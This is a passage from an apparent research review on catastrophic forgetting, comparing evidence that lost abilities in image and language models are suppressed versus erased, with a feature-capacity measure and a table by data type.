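Freezing the lowest layers helped in the biography experiment, which seems to contradict this finding. Zheng and colleagues argue that changes start near the input and accumulate through the higher layers, so the upper layers could change most even when the cause is in the lower ones. That would not explain why resetting only the upper layers helped in image networks. Where forgetting occurs may depend on whether the new task changes how a model handles a type of question or which visual features it needs.

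Two studies from 2026 looked at individual features, the directions in a layer's activations that represent particular patterns such as a colour or a texture. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* measures how clearly a layer represents a feature with vector φ by its allocated capacity:

C = (φ·φ)² / Σ (φ·φⱼ)², summed over all features j in the layer, including φ itself

A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. If two features of equal length are 60° apart, each has a capacity of 0.8. If one of them then fades to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5. Later layers cannot recover information lost to fading or overlap, but they can adapt to a feature that has only changed direction.

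*Putting a Face to Forgetting* tracked these features in a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes. For each task, it rebuilt the final classifier to match the features' new directions, which should restore accuracy if the features are still clear. This worked for the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely helped the others. Most of the forgetting therefore seems to have come from fading. The same network had suppressed one task and partly erased others. Features in two earlier layers gained capacity during training, which seems to conflict with the older finding that early layers stay stable. The experiment was small, and the method only approximates the features a network uses.

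Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, found that more was recoverable in ResNet-18. They identified features that were active on a task's images just after the network learned the task but inactive after it learned later tasks. They then fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones and checked which features became active again. Many did, especially in networks trained with a penalty on changed outputs, but even with the map applied, the share of missing features generally grew with the number of later tasks.

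Filus and colleagues defined lost features strictly, counting a feature as decodable if a classifier could predict it from the new activations with any success. They also fitted the map on images from the old task, so general visual features may account for part of the recovery. Fitting the same map to a network that had never learned the task would show how large that part is.

### Which data types are erased and which are suppressed

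In the experiments on language models, abrupt losses were mostly recoverable, while slow losses over long training were more often permanent. The evidence varies greatly by data type.

| Data type | Current evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics after Greek fine-tuning | Mostly a format problem | Normal scores on replies with an answer line |
| Facts about invented people | Mostly suppressed, with slow erasure | Recovery of facts absent from the retraining |
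| General questions about images | Partly suppressed | Rebound during an unrelated task |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Probably suppressed | Recovery after ten examples, without a control |
| French in a small bilingual model | Suppressed, then largely erased | Relearning almost as slow as in a model that never knew it |
| Image classes | Suppressed in some cases, partly erased in others | Rebuilt classifiers and feature maps |
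| General knowledge and culture in released language models | Untested | Only lost answers counted |
| Personalised image concepts and musical knowledge | Untested | Only scores before and after training |

The strongest cases of erasure are the disappearance of French and the losses that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* attributes to fading, and both come from small networks. None of these studies shows that a large language model erased a whole data type. Janus-Pro's loss of Welsh after chained training runs may be such a case, but a relearning test would have to compare Janus-Pro with a model that never trained on Welsh.

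The method of the biography experiment would suit the culture questions that released models lost most often. A researcher could retrain a model on half of the lost questions and test it on the other half, provided the halves share no facts. If the model recovered the answers it was not retrained on, the concentration of losses in culture would reflect a change in how models respond to those questions rather than a loss of knowledge about sport and films.
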